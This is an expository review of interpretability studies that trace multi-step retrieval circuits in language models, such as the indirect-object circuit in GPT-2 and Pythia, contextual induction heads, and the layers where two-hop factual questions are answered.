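The layers also needn't do the lookups in order. In *baebcabebdea*, the hop from *a* to *b* comes before the hop from *b* to *c*, but with doubling both happen in layer 2, at positions 12 and 7, and layer 3 only joins them. A search for an early layer that does the first lookup and a later one that does the second would miss this. The shortcut works because the intermediate *b* is in the text, so the model can do the second lookup at that position in advance. If the model has to recall the intermediate answer from training, there may be no earlier position where it could do the second lookup.

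## Tracing circuits that chain several lookups in language models

The proofs show how few layers a chain of lookups needs, but they don't show how a model trained on ordinary text carries one out. The best-known attempt to trace such a chain was in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", than to "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including the induction heads in layers 6 and 7.

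Literal induction alone would give the wrong answer, because the last token is "to" and the token after the earlier "to" is "the". A rule that works is to list the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. This is a form of multi-step retrieval, because the model has to find the repeated name before it can copy the other one.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

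The circuit works in four steps:

1. At "and", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", induction heads use this record to attend to "and", while duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both kinds of head write down where the first "John" is.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this position.
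4. Also at the final "to", name-mover heads use the copied position in their queries. This steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The induction heads rely on K-composition, the S-inhibition heads on V-composition and the name movers on Q-composition. From the induction heads onwards, the steps run from the middle of the network almost to its end:

| Heads | Attend from | Attend mainly to | Layers (from one) | Relative depth |
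|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | second "John" | "and" | 6, 7 | 0.50, 0.58 |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | 8, 9 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Name-mover | final "to" | "Mary" | 10, 11 | 0.83, 0.92 |

The model could complete this chain in its first four attention layers, but after training it performs most of it in the second half of the network.

Induction heads would normally raise the logit of "and", but in this circuit later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". To check this, the researchers replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their output on sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as intervening on the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions did less than 8% as much damage.

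The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the output that one head sent along chosen connections with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit of "Mary" then fell relative to that of "John", those connections mattered. They began with heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on.

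### How complete the account is

On average, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit 3.56 higher than "John", which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit leaves 87% of this difference. The circuit suppresses repeated names, so repeating "Mary" should cause errors. As expected, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding another "John" instead did not increase the errors.

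Other results show gaps in the account. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers found eight of these heads, which they call backup name movers. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The circuit includes only attention heads, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

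The researchers also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of them attended to neither name. The researchers took this as a sign of more complex behaviour than in the smaller model.

### A docstring circuit

Researchers traced another chain in a model with four attention layers and no MLPs as it completed a Python docstring, the text that documents a function. Suppose the function's definition lists the arguments *width*, *height* and *colour*, and the docstring has described the first two. The model should name *colour* next. The same marker precedes every argument in the docstring, so literal induction on the marker would repeat an argument already covered. The model has to identify how far the docstring has got and then look up the next argument in the definition.

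The circuit needs only three layers of composition, but a three-layer model of the same design couldn't do the task. The researchers attributed this to chance and expected a three-layer model with more heads or a wider residual stream to learn it. Three-layer models with MLPs did learn it. The training data may also have limited the model, since only about 4 billion of the 22 billion training tokens were Python code. As with the *k*-hop task, we can't predict which trained models will have a circuit from the number of layers it needs.

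One head in the second layer of the four-layer model acts as an induction head and also, less precisely, as a previous-token head. A survey with only one type per head would miss part of this circuit.

### The same steps with different heads in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the indirect-object circuit recurs in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it doesn't learn the task, and the two largest models because of the computation required.

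Tigges and colleagues extracted the circuits automatically, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. This method scores every connection between two components by using gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if that connection carried its value from a corrupted sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then kept the highest-scoring connections and corrupted all the others, looking for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance, up to a limit of 5% of all connections. The scoring takes a fixed number of runs whatever the size of the model, so they could repeat it at many points in training.

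To find out what the heads in these circuits do, they used path patching, as in the GPT-2 study, and measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type:

| Step | Heads expected to account for it |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on the logits | name-mover and copy-suppression heads |
| Effect on the name movers | S-inhibition heads |
| Effect on the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads |

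The expected heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits, and generally for more than half of the effect at the other steps. These shares stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit formed, and they were also high in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays largely the same across model sizes.

Some parts of the circuit differ between models. The larger models' circuits have duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model's does not. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. They hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they suppress the correct name, but help in Pythia because they mostly suppress the repeated name.

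A name mover in layer 5 of the 160-million-parameter model was one of the heads that lost their role during training. Its relative depth was 0.42, much earlier than the name movers in GPT-2 small. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of components. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role in larger models. The list of components also fluctuated less during training in larger models.

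The criteria for classifying heads were fairly loose. A name mover needed a copy score above 10%, while the three in GPT-2 small all scored above 95%. Heads that fed the S-inhibition heads only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also checked their attention patterns by hand. At some steps, nearly half of the effect may come from heads that do something else. The results therefore support the claim that the broad steps recur, but how each step works may differ.

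The pointer seems to recur as well. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as an S-inhibition head only if removing its positional information made the name movers attend less to the right name. Pythia uses rotary attention, which doesn't put positions into the residual stream, so earlier layers presumably reconstruct them in some form, perhaps only as "the first name" or "the second name".

### The most important layer in Pythia and Qwen2.5

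Neither the algorithm nor the number of heads shows whether the circuit stays at the same depth. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time in six models and recorded which removal reduced the logit difference the most:

| Model | Layers | Top head's layer (from one) | Relative depth | Logit difference before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
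| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 17 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

In the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, the top head is in layers 9, 13 and 17. Its layer number rises as the models get deeper, but its relative depth falls. If its relative depth stayed the same as in the smallest model, the head would be in layers 18 and 24 of the two larger ones. The head is at about the same relative depth in those two models, and relatively deeper in the smallest.

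This is weak evidence for any rule, because it covers only one head per model, which Venkatesh chose using 20 sentences. The heads may also do different jobs. In GPT-2 small, layer 9 contains S-inhibition heads and layer 10 contains name movers, so a change in which step is easiest to disrupt would look like a change in depth.

The models also barely did the task in this test. A logit difference of 0.41 makes the right name only 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu measured a difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B, which makes the right name about 55 times as probable. Model size can't plausibly explain the gap, so the prompts or the measurement must differ.

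In Qwen2.5, the top head moves from the last layer to the first, which Venkatesh sees as a reorganisation of the circuit above a certain model size. But a first-layer head can't work like an S-inhibition head or a name mover in GPT-2 small, since those depend on earlier heads. It could be a duplicate-token head, which needs only the tokens themselves, or removing it could just damage everything that later layers compute.

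Several findings point to general damage. Removing the first layer's attention also cut accuracy on factual questions by 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 93% in the 7-billion one, although those questions contain no repeated name to track. Qwen2.5-1.5B has two KV heads per layer, so removing one also removes half of that layer's attention. When Xu removed random sets of five first-layer heads from OLMo 1B, accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week fell by 58 percentage points on average. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, which doesn't test for this kind of damage.

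Without its top head, Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.03. General damage might bring the difference close to zero instead, so this result fits a specific role in the circuit better. But a model that can no longer tell that "John" is repeated might also favour "John" because it occurs twice. Removing other first-layer heads for comparison, or removing the top head's output only at the second "John", would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, the jump from layer 24 to layer 1 is not good evidence that the whole circuit moved.

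### Different patterns of damage in three model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, argues that models from different families do the indirect-object task in different ways. Xu removed four groups of heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which all have 16 layers. Two groups were the induction and previous-token heads that the random-token test had picked out. The other two were the five strongest heads that attend from the end of the sentence mainly to the right name ("name-mover") or mainly to the repeated one ("S-inhibition"). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

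| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The group of heads that matters most differs between models. Removing the heads that caused the 82-point drop in Pythia 1B didn't reduce its accuracy on a year-completion task, so the drop is probably not due to general damage. Removing the induction heads made little difference in any model. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads supply the same pointer as induction heads, so they may compensate for the removed heads here too. Weaker induction heads that fell below Xu's threshold may also compensate.

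These results don't show that the models use different algorithms. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers barely hurts its performance, even though they are central to its circuit. Three models could share a circuit but have backup heads at different steps. Xu also selected heads by attention alone. GPT-2 small has some heads that attend to the right name but lower its logit, and Xu's name-mover test would select these too. Removing such heads would improve performance, which could explain the 7-point gain in Pythia 1B.

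Accuracy is also a misleading measure for OLMoE. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but often ranks some other word, such as a function word, above both. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models on at least one of the two measures, and the models look more alike than their accuracies alone suggest.

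The selected heads are in the second half of the network in all three models, as in GPT-2 small:

| Model | Layers | S-inhibition heads (relative depth) | Name-mover heads (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 8–9 (0.67–0.75) | 10–11 (0.83–0.92) |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 9–13 (0.56–0.81) | 11–14 (0.69–0.88) |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 11–14 (0.69–0.88) | 13–15 (0.81–0.94) |
| OLMoE | 16 | 9–14 (0.56–0.88) | 10–13 (0.63–0.81) |

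OLMo fits the idea of a fixed fraction of depth quite well, but the other two models have wider ranges, and models with 12 and 16 layers are too similar in depth to test the idea properly. The order of the steps is also less clear than in GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, the head that attends most to the repeated name is in layer 13, after four of the five name-mover candidates. The ablations tested these heads only in groups, so some may play no part in the task.

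Xu also tested three other tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same most important group of heads "at comparable effect size". The claim depends heavily on that qualification. On a task that gives two people's home cities and then asks for one of them again, OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads, with drops of 32 and 38 points, which look fairly comparable.

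Attention patterns can be unreliable evidence of what a head does. In Pythia 1B, on the same task, removing the five heads that best matched the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads attended to the right city but gave the wrong one nearly as much attention, and most were mainly attention sinks.

Xu also writes that GPT-2 small can't do the indirect-object task, reporting an accuracy of 13%. However, that model is a replica that Xu lists as trained on a different collection of web text. OpenAI's own GPT-2 small got 79.7% right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The low score therefore reflects the replica's training more than what a model of this size can learn.

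### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-parameter model

All these models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh describes the evidence as mixed because the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represent. Xu cites the study as evidence that models use different heads for the same task.

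This suggests that finding the important heads in a large model is easier than explaining them. Because the study used a different task, it can't show whether the indirect-object circuit exists in a model of that size, or at what depth.

### Induction heads that take context into account

In GPT-2 small, the induction heads pass their result to later heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes the reverse order, in which other heads first extract information about the context and induction heads then use it. The researchers studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

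The test sequences repeat random tokens in several different orders. Suppose the chunks *abc*, *bca* and *cba* follow one another at random. After *c*, the next token is *a* in the chunk *bca* but *b* in the chunk *cba*. A head that attended equally to every token that had followed *c* couldn't distinguish these cases. In harder sequences, the chunks form larger repeating groups, so the model also has to identify the current group.

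All three models learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. Some induction heads, called static, attended to all the earlier successors of a token. Others, called adaptive, learned to pick the successor from the right kind of chunk. The static heads were in earlier layers than the adaptive ones, similar to the order in Claude Haiku 3.5, where literal induction comes before fuzzy induction.

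Adaptive and static heads also behave differently on ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adaptive head in layer 20 attended more to "Antonio", while a static head in layer 3 attended about equally to both cities. Across 32 prompts of this kind, adaptive heads favoured the right continuation, while static heads favoured neither.

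To find the source of the context information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before. For some heads, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. Information about larger groups always appeared in later layers than information about single chunks, as expected if the model builds one from the other.

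A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also tested whether the induction heads use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they removed one head in layer 14 that attends to the previous token. An induction head in layer 15 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right context. The removed head must therefore supply more than the identity of the previous token, which the induction head can evidently get from elsewhere. Removing all the heads with good probe scores also made the models' predictions much worse, far more than removing random heads did.

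This is good causal evidence of a chain, and the main results also held in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. However, the simpler sequences may not strictly require multi-step retrieval. An induction head that matched the last two or three tokens, like those in the two-layer models, could usually identify the chunk in a single lookup. The larger groups are a stronger test because the relevant context can be further back.

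The evidence on depth is more limited. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so the static head in layer 3 is at a relative depth of 0.11, the linked pair in layers 14 and 15 is at 0.50 and 0.54, and the adaptive head in layer 20 is at 0.71. Static heads also come earlier than adaptive heads in the other two Qwen2.5 models, but that order is consistent with either a fixed layer number or a fixed fraction of depth.

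## Probing the layers where two-hop factual questions are answered

In the circuits described so far, the prompt contains every piece of information the model has to connect. But to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to recall two facts from its weights, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, because the prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin. Researchers call each recall a hop, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it connects the two hops.

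Literal induction can't answer a two-hop factual question because there is no earlier passage to copy from. The layers where a model recalls facts are therefore a poor guide to where its induction heads are. But these questions can show how a model orders lookups that depend on each other. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Texas without naming the state. If the model really takes two steps, Texas has to be available before the layers that look up its capital. The doubling method can't shorten this chain, since "Texas" isn't in the text.

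Two-hop questions can be hard even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question that took seven short sentences to state in full.

### Do models use the intermediate fact?

A model could also answer "Austin" without using Texas as an intermediate step, perhaps because Dallas and Austin often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

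For the first hop, they converted the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" directly into token probabilities. They then checked whether "Stevie" was more probable there than in a prompt about a different song, or one with a different relation to the same song. For the second hop, they nudged the residual stream in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses the bridge entity, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that changed in the expected direction, at the best layer:

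| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| First hop, different relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The evidence for the first hop gets stronger with model size, but the evidence for the second does not. Results also differ widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. For prompts asking for the president of the country with a given anthem, the second-hop figure was above 0.8 at all three sizes. However, the test counts only the direction of each change, so many of the effects could be tiny.

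Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, provide stronger causal evidence from a single example, the Dallas question in Claude Haiku 3.5. They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute made of 30 million features and traced which features contributed to "Austin". One path ran from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for "capital", to Austin. Another path that bypassed Texas also contributed.

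They then tested the path in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. But this is a selected example, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also give no layer numbers for the two steps, so the example supports the claim that the model chains them but doesn't show in which layers this happens.

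### First hop in earlier layers, second hop in later ones

To locate the two hops, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a method called Patchscopes, which has the model describe its own hidden states. Take the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono:

1. They run the question and record the residual-stream vector at one position and layer, such as "Imagine" in layer 9.
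2. They run a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. They replace the vector for "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue. If it writes about John Lennon, they conclude that the recorded vector encodes him.

The study tested six models and excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". It also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the end of the question, seven layers at a time, to find the layers where information about the performer moves to the end. The table gives the average layer at which each step first appeared in correctly answered questions. The column for the move combines results from the blocking experiment and two methods of decoding the bridge entity at the end of the question.

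| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at "Imagine" | Information reaches the end | Answer, at the end | Relative depth of bridge entity and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 0.28, 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 0.28, 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 0.34, 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 0.17, 0.44 |
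| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 0.14, 0.38 |

(The published layers may count from zero, in which case every relative depth is up to 0.03 too low.)

The steps occur in the expected order in all six models. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers compute the bridge entity at the end of its description, middle layers pass it on, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer.

The averages don't rule out other routes, though. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions. It sometimes found the bridge entity at the end of the question too, but in three of the models the bridge entity first appeared there at a later layer, on average, than the answer did. In Llama 3 70B, the average was layer 35.2 for the bridge entity and layer 30.7 for the answer. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that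 the order was reversed in any particular question.

### When the bridge entity arrives too late

Models often answer two factual questions correctly on their own but get the combined question wrong. Suppose a model looks up state capitals in layers 5 to 15 but doesn't work out that Dallas is in Texas until layer 18. It can answer each question separately, but if it is asked for the capital of the state Dallas is in, the layers that look up capitals have already run by the time Texas is available. Two lookups need very few layers in principle, so the failure would come from the order of the layers rather than a lack of them.

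Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They recorded the vector at one position after a later layer, then reran the question with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model process a partly finished result with layers it had already used. They tried every pair of later and earlier layers on questions that a model got wrong even though it could supply each fact separately. For 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair produced the right answer.

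This shows that the model often has the knowledge to finish the chain if it gets another pass through its earlier layers, but not that one fixed correction would repair that many answers. An answer counted as repaired if any one combination of layers worked, and there are 496 combinations in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer model. Some of the successes may be luck, and the larger number of attempts could partly explain why Llama 3 70B did better than Llama 3 8B.

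The hypothesis also predicts that the bridge entity appears in later layers when the model answers incorrectly. It appeared later in four of the six models, by 3.0 layers in Llama 3 8B but only 0.2 in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same failure in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data contained every fact on its own but combined only some of them into two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed near chance.

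The bridge entity was available by layer 5, so the first hop was not the problem. When the model recalled a single fact, its lower layers looked it up and its upper layers only converted the result into an output. Training therefore did not push the upper layers to learn the fact. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, and the model succeeded on all types of new question. It still ran eight layers, so this result suggests that success depends on the knowledge in the later layers rather than on how many layers remain after the first hop.

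In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a known person. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on it.

Shi then replaced the vector at the end of the description ("the country of citizenship of …") with one that the original model produces for the country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. The later layers could evidently do the second hop once they received the bridge entity in a usable form. Before any fine-tuning, the model answered 68% of questions correctly with the replacement, compared with 51% using its own facts. So some failures that occur without fine-tuning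 also seem to come from how the model represents the bridge entity.

Another of Shi's experiments supports the claim about timing more directly. Inserting the correct bridge entity into layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B restored much of the second hop, while inserting it into late layers did not. Unlike back-patching, this test supplies the correct bridge entity and varies only the layer where it is inserted.

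### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work hop by hop on longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. An example with three hops would be "the capital of the country where the author of Hamlet was born", which leads through Shakespeare and England to London. The table gives the average earliest layer at which they could decode the first bridge entity (here Shakespeare) at the end of the subject, "Hamlet", and the answer at the end of the question:

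| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable in Llama 3 more than a layer before the first bridge entity does. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is hard to reconcile with a circuit that must finish each hop before starting the next.

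This is the only case in the table where the answer comes before the first bridge entity on average. In other cases, the answer comes before later bridge entities. With three hops, for example, it appears before the second bridge entity in both models. At the end of a four-hop question, the whole order is reversed. In Llama 3, the first, second and third bridge entities appear at that position at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1, and the answer at 4.2. But the hop-by-hop account places the first hop at the subject, so the order at the end of the question is a weaker test of that account.

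Averages can hide inversion in individual questions. Among questions that Llama 3 answered correctly and where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues write that they observe no inversion with two hops, but this is true only of their average.

An early reading could also be a false positive. Patchscopes inserts each recorded vector into every layer of the second prompt. Biran and colleagues' version does this three times per layer, or 96 times in a 32-layer model. Liu and colleagues recognise that vectors from early layers can produce common names, such as countries and cities, by chance, so they repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion in Llama 3 remained, but in one version the gap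 shrank to 0.17 layers (5.76 compared with 5.93).

The choice of questions may also matter. Liu and colleagues required a model to know each individual fact, but they don't describe a filter like Biran and colleagues' for answers that can be guessed from part of the question. For example, London is a likely guess for a question that mentions *Hamlet* and asks for a capital, regardless of the steps in between. Long chains are harder to complete, so guessable answers could make up a larger share of the correctly answered four-hop questions than of the two-hop ones.

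### Broad recall instead of one circuit per hop

Liu and colleagues propose that models first recall many related entities at once and then select among them. In the *Hamlet* example, MLPs in early layers might make Shakespeare, England and London all somewhat active. Attention in deeper layers would then pick out the entity that answers the question. A hop-by-hop chain would be one likely route among several. If we consider only that route and direct recall, the probability of the right answer is

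$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{chain})\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) \;+\; P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct})$$

where $e_i$ is the entity that the *i*-th hop leads to and $r_i$ is the relation it uses. If every hop works 80% of the time, a chain of two works 64% of the time and a chain of four only 41%. Direct recall doesn't have to get through each hop, so it could contribute relatively more on longer chains. That would fit the increase in inversion with the number of hops.

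Under the proposal, putting a later vector into an early layer (back-patching) might work by strengthening the early recall of the answer instead of giving the model time for a second hop. The success of back-patching doesn't show which explanation is right.

As with a probe, reading the answer from layer 4 doesn't show that the model uses it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that run the same layers repeatedly. Information about the next entity in a chain builds up while information about the current one is still present, but this doesn't show that the model uses the current entity to retrieve the next one.

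Failure to decode an entity is also weak evidence about whether the model uses it. When Shi converted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states directly into token probabilities, the bridge entity was almost never among the ten most likely tokens at the end of its description. But inserting the bridge entity there changed the answers.

To test whether early recall has an effect, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject and recorded the resulting activations. They inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early activations lowered the probability more near the end of the question than at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing them lowered the probability much less near the end than at the subject.

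The causal evidence for early recall is strongest in GPT-J, but the answer precedes the first bridge entity on average only in Llama 3, where the early answer may have little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of early recall as hypothesis-driven. Their results are good evidence against a strict rule that every bridge entity must be readable before the answer, but they don't show that models usually skip the intermediate steps.

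### Depth across sizes and families

The widest comparison within a family is between Llama 3 8B and 70B in Biran and colleagues' study. In the 8B model, the bridge entity appears at about layer 9 and the answer at about layer 14. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they appear at layers 27.1 and 30.7. These positions are much closer to the same fraction of depth, which would be about layers 22 and 34, than to the same layer numbers. However, the distance between the two steps hardly changes, from 4.6 layers in the smaller model to 3.6 in the larger one, so it does not grow in proportion to the network's depth.

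The Llama 2 and Pythia pairs are more consistent with a fixed layer number, since the steps move by at most 1.2 layers in either direction. But the larger models in these pairs have only eight and four more layers, respectively, than the smaller ones. Among the three models with 32 layers, the average layer for the bridge entity varies by 3.5 layers.

The choice of questions has a similar effect. Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions that it answered correctly, and found the bridge entity at layer 8.9 and the answer at layer 13.5. Liu and colleagues did the same with different questions and found them at layers 4.6 and 10.1. A difference of three or four layers between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the studies used the same questions.

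Shi's comparison relies on an intervention instead of decoding. It identifies the earliest layer from which one can block all attention to the bridge position and still keep at least 90% of a model's correct answers. By that layer, the model has mostly finished reading the bridge entity:

| Model | Layers | Reading ends | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 26 | 0.72 |
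| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 24 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 36 | 0.75 |

The layer number rises from 24 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 36 in the larger one. This is closer to layer 41, where a fixed fraction of the model's depth would put it, than to layer 24, where a fixed layer number would. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters differ more in relative depth than the two Qwen2.5 models do, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size for where a model finishes processing the bridge entity.
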